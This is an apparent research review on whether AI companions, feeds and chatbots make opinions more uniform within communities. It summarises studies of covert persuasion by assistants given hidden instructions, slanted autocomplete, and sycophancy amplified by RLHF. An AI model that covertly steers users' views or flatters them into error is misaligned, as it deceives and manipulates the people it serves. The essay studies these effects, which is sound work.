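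Past exposure to an algorithm may also affect the results. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people still followed those accounts after it was turned off, so the posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This could explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, where everyone studied was already a user and many had been for years. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that the team recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds. This explanation also fits a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised.

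The explanation is uncertain. Only about 1,200 of the people in the X experiment started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may respond differently to what they read. In NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the leaders of the 2020 project said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the experiments might have been too short, that the platforms had been around too long, or that people get information from many other places. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the newest-first experiment, so the control group did not have the ordinary feed throughout.

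On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for everyone, from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. This was rather different from what Pariser feared. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, while those of Republicans and independents moved right. The sample was too small to establish this difference firmly, but the result suggests that pushing everyone in the same direction can widen the gap between two communities if only one is receptive.

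### What the experiments could not detect

The null results are weaker evidence about communities than they first appear, because their headline findings compare the average attitudes of people with altered and unaltered feeds. An average can stay the same while individual opinions become more alike. If the four people in community A all moved from 1, 3, 5 and 7 to 4, their average would still be 4. Nyhan and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they checked whether people held the standard set of liberal or conservative positions. That did not change either, which is modest evidence against the worry.

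The experiments also changed the feeds of scattered individuals. In the like-minded experiment, roughly one in 20,000 of Facebook's American users had a changed feed, so almost all their friends' feeds stayed the same. If a feed makes a town's opinions more uniform mainly by changing what neighbours say to each other, these experiments would miss most of the effect. To measure it, researchers would need to change the feeds of some whole towns or congregations, leave others alone, and compare how much the members of each disagree among themselves. Studies of whether AI companions make communities more uniform would need the same design.

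### How much carries over to chatbots

Research on filter bubbles gives reason to be sceptical when someone infers a change in opinion from a change in what people see. One explanation Nyhan and colleagues give for their null result is that Facebook is a small part of most people's information, and politics is a small part of Facebook. A similar explanation applies to companions for now, because they are still a small part of most teenagers' social lives. It would apply less if companions took over a large share of conversation, as people who worry about their influence assume they will.

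Unlike a chatbot, a feed can only rank what somebody has already written. Nyhan and colleagues could not reduce like-minded posts any further without leaving some users with almost empty feeds, and a small sect may not produce enough good videos to fill an evening. A chatbot can write a new argument for anyone who asks, which should strengthen the effect in small communities if the chatbot takes the community's side. It also replaces many authors with one, and even in a one-sided feed, authors sometimes contradict each other.

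However, mainstream models give similar answers, which would tend to bring different communities' opinions closer together. These models also seldom express the contempt that made people on X feel colder towards the other party, so they will probably do less than X to make opponents dislike each other. None of the feed experiments compared a feed with a chatbot, so these predictions are untested.

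Unlike a video, a chatbot can also respond to a user's particular reason for disagreeing, which should make it more persuasive. Researchers have tested this difference more than any of the others. But conversation gives the user more control too. In the YouTube experiments, people with strong views chose more videos from their own side than they would have by picking at random, even when the recommendations were balanced. Chatbot users can phrase a question to invite the answer they want.

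Feeds also store what their users do, so memory makes less difference than it might seem, but companions store a different kind of information. X might record that a man lingered on a video about immigration, while his AI companion might have a note that he lost his job and blames immigrants. A reply that draws on that note could be more persuasive, and the note could shape his conversations for years, much as the accounts people followed on X kept shaping their feeds. So memory should make any influence last longer, whether or not it makes communities more uniform.

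None of the feed experiments lasted more than about three months, so they don't show what years of stored conversation would do. If companions work like X's algorithm, taking them away from long-term users may change nothing, even if the companions had a large effect early on. A better test would be to give companions to people who have never had one.

Privacy is the difference most likely to work against uniformity. In Colorado, people heard their neighbours agree with them, whereas someone alone with a chatbot doesn't hear what the neighbours think and has no audience to impress. A teenager who would never voice a doubt in front of the congregation can raise it with a chatbot, and if many do so, the congregation's private views may become more varied than its public ones. But nobody else sees the chatbot's reply and can object to it, as people can under a public post. Privacy may therefore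 let individuals' views drift further while weakening the group's influence on them. Neither effect has been tested directly, and this judgement would no longer hold if companions told users what others in the community believe or joined the group chat.

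## How far does talking to an AI change what people think?

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant to find out what happens when software people use every day quietly argues with them. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota signed up in the summer of 2026 and used it for four weeks for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. Those who already used another chatbot could import its notes about them, which made the new assistant feel familiar sooner.

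The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the first group, 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. In the second, 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. It could do this only where the argument fit naturally into a conversation about a related topic, such as jobs or money, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. For example, if a supporter of basic income asked for help with a household budget, the reply might mention what the policy would cost. In the third group, 632 people kept the ordinary assistant and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

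Eight weeks of passing remarks moved people by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant took. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the remarks would have shifted about 1 percentage point of the electorate, too little to distinguish from zero. The conversation would have shifted 21 points.

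### Why so little got through

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see basic income mentioned. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics news story and some suggested economic topics to everybody's home screen. 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen it because it is easy to work into talk about everyday life. Questions about immigration made up 0.3% of conversations and questions about abortion 0.04%.

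The assistant rarely made its argument, but that explains only part of the small effect. About half the group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and the estimated effect on those people was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered few, but their opinions moved no further. The remarks were also short. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences mentioning basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

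Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation minutes after it ended, whereas many people in the stealth group had last seen a remark days or weeks earlier. Among people who had discussed a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099. Those people may differ from the rest, but the result suggests that the remarks had some effect that soon wore off.

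Secrecy itself doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since a hidden slant can work fairly well when people are already discussing the subject. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, hidden instructions told it to stress the benefits for mental health, and for the others it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations in one task, five times the effect that the remarks about basic income had over eight weeks.

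The field experiment is the best evidence so far against the idea that an ordinary assistant could reshape its users' politics without their noticing. The users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it, though they used it just as much. A company whose assistant tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers.

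The experiment is weaker evidence about companions and communities. The participants were all adults, they had had the assistant for only a month when the arguments began, and they used it mostly for practical help. The experiment covered only one issue, and few Americans have firm opinions on it, which probably made the participants easier to persuade. As in the feed experiments, hardly any of the participants' neighbours or friends received the same treatment.

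A companion that a community had chosen for its views might not face the same shortage of openings to discuss them. Someone who opens a Bible app wants to talk about religion, so the app does not have to wait for the subject to come up. It also would not drive users away by being open about its religious viewpoint. Conversations in such an app would be more like the open treatment than the stealth one.

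### What one conversation can do

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the conversation is guaranteed to take place because researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The researchers then compare people's opinions before and after. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

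The team examined what makes one model more persuasive than another. Using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Later training mattered more, as two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were equal in size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a second model to predict which replies would persuade people, and used it to pick the best of a dozen candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. A church or party would therefore not need a leading laboratory's help to build a persuasive chatbot.

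Personalisation added less than half a point on average and never more than one. This counts against the idea that a companion's memory would make it far more persuasive, but the models had little personal information to use. They had at most the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, while a companion could also know about a divorce, a religious crisis and an estranged brother.

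The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and it worked better than storytelling or appeals to the person's moral values. Models that made more claims were also less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

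The amount of text AI can produce also explains why it now persuades people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, some of whom had special coaching, in more than 11,000 conversations. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the amount of text a human can produce. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information.

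AI now argues better than people, at least in writing and with strangers, though Barnes's case for worrying about companions did not depend on this. These debates were between strangers, so they don't show how much friendship would add to an AI's persuasiveness.

A smaller experiment found almost no change in people's opinions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people discuss controversial topics, most of them in a debate with a chatbot that took its own position. The participants barely changed their views, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. With so few people, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few points. The chatbot's shift may also help explain why the result differed from those of the large experiments, since a chatbot that yields whenever its user disagrees has little chance of changing that user's mind. The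 large experiments prevented such shifts by giving their chatbots firm instructions to argue one side.

### Do dissenters move more than their neighbours?

Opinions within a community converge only if dissenters move more than people who already agree, and the British experiments suggest that they do. In the work of Hackenburg and colleagues, the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points overall and those who initially disagreed by 15.2. For the most persuasive combination of model and instructions, the team estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Part of the reason is that someone already at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up.

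We can apply these averages to the example about restricting cars. Community A's answers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its companions argue against restrictions. If we treat the people at 5 and 7 as dissenters who each move 1.5 points, and the two who already agree each move 0.4, the average movement is 0.95, close to what the British experiments found. The answers become 0.6, 2.6, 3.5 and 5.5, and the variance within the community falls from 5 to 3.1. If B's companions argue just as well for restrictions, B's variance falls by the same amount and the gap between the two communities' averages grows from 2 points to 3.9.

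Conversations like those researchers have already tested could, in theory, make opinion uniform within each community while moving communities further apart. The calculation assumes that everyone has the conversation, that each AI argues for its community's majority view, that the effect lasts, and that all dissenters are equally easy to persuade. In the open conversations about basic income, people with strong opinions changed their views somewhat less than those near the middle, though this result depended on the method of analysis.

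The same persuasive power would have the opposite effect if the AI argued against people's views. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each person's view, and this brought the two camps closer together. Supporters of basic income moved 0.42 standard deviations against it, and opponents moved 0.22 towards it.

AI conversations would also have to change a community's opinions one issue at a time. In the experiments reported in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued for their own opinion while an AI partner argued against it. They softened their position on that issue and thought better of people on the other side, but their views on three other issues did not change. Changing one opinion in a short conversation doesn't seem to change others, even those that may go together in party politics, such as opinions on guns and taxes.

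### From opinions to actions

People can also change what they do without changing what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. These participants were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also gave more money to the organisations behind the petitions.

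How well a version of the chatbot changed attitudes did not predict how well it got people to sign the petition. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, the instruction to supply facts was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. The two effects also occurred in different groups, with attitudes changing mostly among people who had not supported the petition and the extra signatures coming mostly from people who already did.

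Both effects could make a community look more united. Facts would persuade some doubters, and encouragement would lead quiet supporters to show their support publicly, which could happen without anyone's opinion changing. A resident who sees forty neighbours' names under a petition may conclude that the whole street agrees, when the chatbot has only prompted existing supporters to sign. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the results may not carry over to harder choices such as whom to marry or whether to leave a church.

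### How long does it last?

A month after participants in the 2025 British experiments talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Researchers tracked the effect of the hidden slant about social media for longer and saw it fade further, from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The most lasting change in belief was that, for eight weeks, people who had talked to the slanted assistant remained less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful. Nobody knows how quickly the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded, because Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned follow-up survey.

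Fading greatly changes the result in the community example. If 40% of each person's movement remains after the month, the variance in community A rises back from 3.1 to about 4.2, not far below its original 5.

A companion could repeat itself, though. Suppose that each conversation has the same immediate effect and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total then climbs towards a ceiling:

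total effect = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − *r*)

If people have one conversation a month and 40% of the effect remains by the next one, the combined effect can reach at most about 1.7 times that of a single conversation. If they have one a week and the effect fades at the same rate, about 81% remains by the next conversation, and the limit is roughly five times the single effect. On these assumptions, how often people return to a subject matters more than how good the arguments are.

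Assuming that every conversation has the same effect probably overstates the total change. The tenth conversation about basic income would repeat much of the first, and the people who were easiest to persuade would already have shifted their views. The weekly surveys in the field experiment showed no build-up over eight weeks, but the remarks there were so rare and brief that there was little to accumulate. An experiment in which people have the same long argument every week for a year would settle the question, but it would be hard to keep participants for that long.

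### Influence without an argument

Some AI tools influence people without appearing to argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

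In 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. As some of them typed, the software offered phrases in favour of the tests, which they could accept with a keystroke. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. This is about as far as the open conversation moved people on basic income, although the issues differ. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

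About 30% of those who saw the suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions moved too. Most people considered the suggestions balanced and denied that they had been influenced. The second experiment covered the death penalty, felons' right to vote, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, and they again found that people who saw suggestions moved towards the software's side, while those who saw none did not.

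The researchers can't yet say why people's opinions change. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, or one side's points may come to mind more easily. The researchers also didn't test whether the change lasts.

Like the paid discussions of social media, these experiments gave people a subject to think about. An autocomplete tool that favours one side of the fracking debate can't influence a user who never writes about fracking. But it doesn't require a separate conversation about the subject, because it makes suggestions whenever someone writes about it. If everyone in a community used the same slanted tool for letters, sermons and school essays, it could affect the arguments that members hear from each other as well as their private opinions.

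### Does an emotional bond add influence?

Barnes expected companions to persuade people through attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such attachment forms. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

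People who talked to a warm version of the AI felt 10 points better understood on a scale from 0 to 100, and 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. They also saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points. Over the month, the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4 as the novelty wore off, but the sadness at parting grew. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than very warm ones.

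People can become attached to an AI without it changing what they think. The closest measure of influence was reliance, which combined acting on the AI's advice with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6, so what people talked about seems to have mattered more than how warm the model was.

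One opinion that did change was about AI consciousness. After a month with a warm version, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, though most still doubted it. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. A companion has a chance to persuade people of this every day, because every chat with a friendly machine gives its user some reason to wonder whether it is conscious, whereas basic income hardly ever comes up.

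The same design could test whether a warm AI is better at political persuasion. Half the participants debated policy with a model that argued for a proposal, and rated their support before and after each conversation. The paper's main findings concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an experiment in which warm and competent chatbots persuaded more people to give to charity. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites two experiments. In one, people trusted an outgoing AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse. In the other, warmth did not make people more willing to accept chatbots. In the basic income experiment, the stealth effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

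A bond might matter mainly because it leads to conversations that the basic income experiment lacked. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice on five successive days, and those with a personalised model came to differ in how they sought advice and what they shared. Someone who tells a companion about a quarrel with a parent or a doubt about God raises the subject unprompted. But the adjustment that made Kirk and colleagues' model warmer also made it more sycophantic, so an affectionate companion may get more chances to change its user's mind but make less use of them.

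### Do warnings help?

The simplest defence against AI persuasion is to warn people about it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. It explained that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect. People's general trust in AI did not measurably fall, so the warning seems to have made them more careful without putting them off the technology.

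Labelling a chatbot as AI reduces its influence much less than showing people its instructions. Since August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot makers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on 1,500 British adults. A persuasive chatbot moved their views 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it. Nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to a machine. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These people argued back more but didn't end the conversation sooner.

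Warnings did not protect people from biased writing suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias beforehand and others straight afterwards, but their opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. "Nothing helped," the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each suggestion, but Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though they gave it before the conversation. A more likely but untested explanation is that a warning helps people resist claims they recognise as somebody else's, while writers soon come to regard suggested text as their own.

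Even where warnings work, about half of the effect remains, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to them. They also cite earlier research that found disclosure adds little when the intention to persuade is already obvious. Someone who installs a Catholic companion to become a more faithful Catholic knows which way it will argue, so a warning would tell them nothing new. Their eight-year-old might not know, but these experiments tested warnings only on adults.

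## Do chatbots echo each user or pull everyone towards the same views?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Chatbots in everyday use seldom have such instructions on questions like car restrictions or basic income. Their shared training pulls all users towards similar answers, while sycophancy leads them to repeat each user's own views. Neither effect alone would make opinion uniform within each community while preserving differences between communities, so the worry depends on how the two combine.

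### How a taste for agreement becomes a habit

Early chatbots often agreed with their users. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five of them 333 opinions adapted from tweets, on subjects such as abortion and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed three times as often as they disagreed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's ratings. The developer first uses the ratings to build a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The gap between two replies' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how much its behaviour can change.

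In the simplest case, all replies that agree with the user get one score and all replies that correct the user get another. The mathematics then reduces to a single line:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (raters' odds of preferring agreement)ᵏ

Here *k* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. As an invented example, suppose a user states a false belief and the untrained chatbot would agree 30% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 7. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, or 3 to 2. After training, the chatbot agrees 39% of the time if *k* is 1 and 76% of the time if *k* is 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency to agree in the chatbot.

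If raters like replies that support whatever the user said, the chatbot will learn to agree with people on both sides of a dispute, even if the raters themselves lean neither left nor right. The formula also suggests that sycophancy should be weakest on false claims the chatbot almost never endorsed before training, because multiplying tiny odds of agreeing still leaves them small. It should be worse on questions where the chatbot could easily go either way, which probably include many moral and political ones.

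Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they scored 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Replies endorsing the error scored higher on average in roughly 30% to 40% of cases. When they picked the best-scoring reply from larger pools, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on ratings therefore also teaches chatbots to correct people, although the fully trained model in the experiment was more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

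The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as users do when they click a thumbs-up button. They also suggest subtracting points for agreement during training, which would require a reliable way to detect it.

Chatbots also become more agreeable when users keep arguing. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding that several rounds of argument produce two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. Conversations with companions are long, so users have many chances to keep arguing.

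### What an agreeable chatbot does to people

The best-known study of the consequences, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is about quarrels rather than politics. It found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models said they were not in 51% of cases.

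The team then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who got a version that didn't flatter them. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, but people trusted it more and were keener to use it again. If two neighbours who have fallen out over a fence both consult such a chatbot, each may become surer of being right, which would make opinion in their community less uniform.

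*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the paper reports the reverse for chatbots that challenged people. Most people preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one was highly biased.

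The researchers found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A companion could therefore be warm and supportive without making users more extreme, if it mentioned facts from both sides.

However, Rathje's team had made its chatbots more agreeable or more disagreeable than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models in the same study had no effect on political attitudes. They also note that Cheng's team compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, which doesn't show how either compares with no chatbot.

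To fill that gap, they ran an experiment in which 1,500 people each faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest, how much money to give away and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then had no conversation, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Finally, they made their choice.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no conversation. The authors also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

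The likely explanation is that a flattering adviser can still raise points the user had missed, and a user who expects flattery can allow for it. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, so it was probably not unusually honest.

Most of the decisions were economic, though, and a congregation is unlikely to care how its members divide an imaginary portfolio. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a smaller study, had 200 people discuss more political topics (content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics) with an ordinary chatbot, an objective one or one of two sycophantic ones. The chatbot's style made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions. The objective version was more likely than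 the ordinary one to make people less confident, and they found it less respectful and less satisfying. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest effects on opinion.

These experiments suggest that ordinary sycophancy slows the spread of a common view more than it drives people to extremes. Stronger flattery can drive them to extremes, at least on political questions where they already have a side.

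### Does knowing the user make it worse?

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found only partial support for the common assumption that a companion will use what it learns about its user to agree more. They gave nine models questions with and without an invented description of the user, covering traits such as age, education and personality. With the description, the models generally offered more emotional validation.

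Whether the models also gave way on matters of opinion depended on their role. When someone asked for personal advice, the description made the models more likely to question the person's view of the problem. In a debate between equals, it made them more open to the other side. The researchers also staged ten-round debates between two copies of a model. The copy defending a position changed sides more often when its opponent drew on personal experience.

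This is a particular problem for companions, because most act as friends rather than advisers. A user who says "after what happened to my brother, I can't believe that" is making the same kind of appeal that wore the defender down. But the users in this study were imaginary, and the long debates involved only one model, so real friendships with a companion may work differently.

### Do people choose the echo?

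In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao reported an early experiment on searching with a chatbot. People asked a chatbot more one-sided questions than they asked a conventional search engine, and their questions were even more one-sided when the chatbot shared their opinion. Since then, chatbots have become companions as well as search tools, and researchers have begun to study which chatbots people choose and what happens when people keep using them.

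Many people pick a chatbot that shares their politics when given the choice. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants could choose a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to help them check news headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, but so did 75.4% of moderates and more than a third of conservatives. If people in a community made similar choices, many would still hear views from the other side.

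In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary version, which was already fairly agreeable, and thought it less useful. They also found no sign that newer models are more sycophantic than older ones.

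Ibrahim's team also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. By the end, users of the agreeable version were nearly as inclined to turn to it for advice as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with people. The researchers link the lower satisfaction to users comparing their friends with the chatbot, since friends had lost much of their advantage in making them feel understood.

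In a separate experiment, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot made people expect that a friend would need more effort to understand them, and made them more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. A woman who has discussed her doubts about the local school with a companion may not raise them with other parents, who then don't learn that she shares their doubts. The effects were small, but they suggest that chatbots that agree with their users could reduce open disagreement in a community without changing anyone's opinion.

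The three-week study also found that people who used the agreeable chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and that their certainty did not grow over time. This is evidence against an echo effect that keeps getting stronger. But the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so a real AI companion might have had a stronger effect.

### How alike are the models?

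People who use different chatbots may still hear the same things, because different models can give the same answers to simple questions. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty developers to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on, in one word, up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" 95% of those for a tool. When the models could pick any word in English, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

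In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The top answer had an average share of 63%. That share would have been 12% if the models had picked answers in proportion to how common the words are in their training text, so they were not simply repeating the most common words.

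Parikh also looked at models partway through training. The models moved most towards the usual answers when developers trained them on examples of good replies, before the stage that uses people's preferences. Sycophancy and sameness therefore have partly separate origins, and a developer could reduce one without much affecting the other.

Chatbots that all answer "oak" when asked to name a tree may still differ on abortion. The main evidence on longer answers is *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. As Parikh describes it, the team gave language models 26,000 open-ended requests and found that each model repeated itself and, more strikingly, that different models gave similar answers. Reward models also gave the highest scores to the most typical answers. But the team measured similarity with software that converts texts into numbers, and later researchers showed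 that this method counts 20% to 32% of pairs of different answers as alike. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this. Parikh also cites a Center for AI Safety dashboard in which models forced to choose between outcomes rank them almost identically, which is stronger evidence of shared values than naming the same tree.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compares the factual claims people get from chatbots with those they would find on the web. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They broke the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured their variety with a formula ecologists use for species. The score is the number of equally common claims that would have the same variety. Four equally common claims score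 4, but if one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

All 27 models scored lower for variety than the top Google results. The best of them, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than search, though University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives the figure as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The comparison somewhat overstates the variety people get from search, because it pools up to forty web pages per topic and hardly anyone reads that many.

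Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, except in one family, and giving a model search results to draw on increased variety considerably. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of the same text. Models also tended to reproduce the English Wikipedia's account of a country rather than the account in the country's own language. This difference was clear for five of the eight countries the team could check. A Brazilian and an American who ask in English about a Brazilian president will probably both get an English-speaker's view.

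Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review the evidence and describe a loop in which models favour common phrases and ideas, people borrow them, and the borrowed text makes them more common still. The resulting shared view leans towards that of wealthy English-speaking societies, which the training text over-represents. They cite findings that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style, and that AI-written college application essays vary less within social groups than essays written by people.

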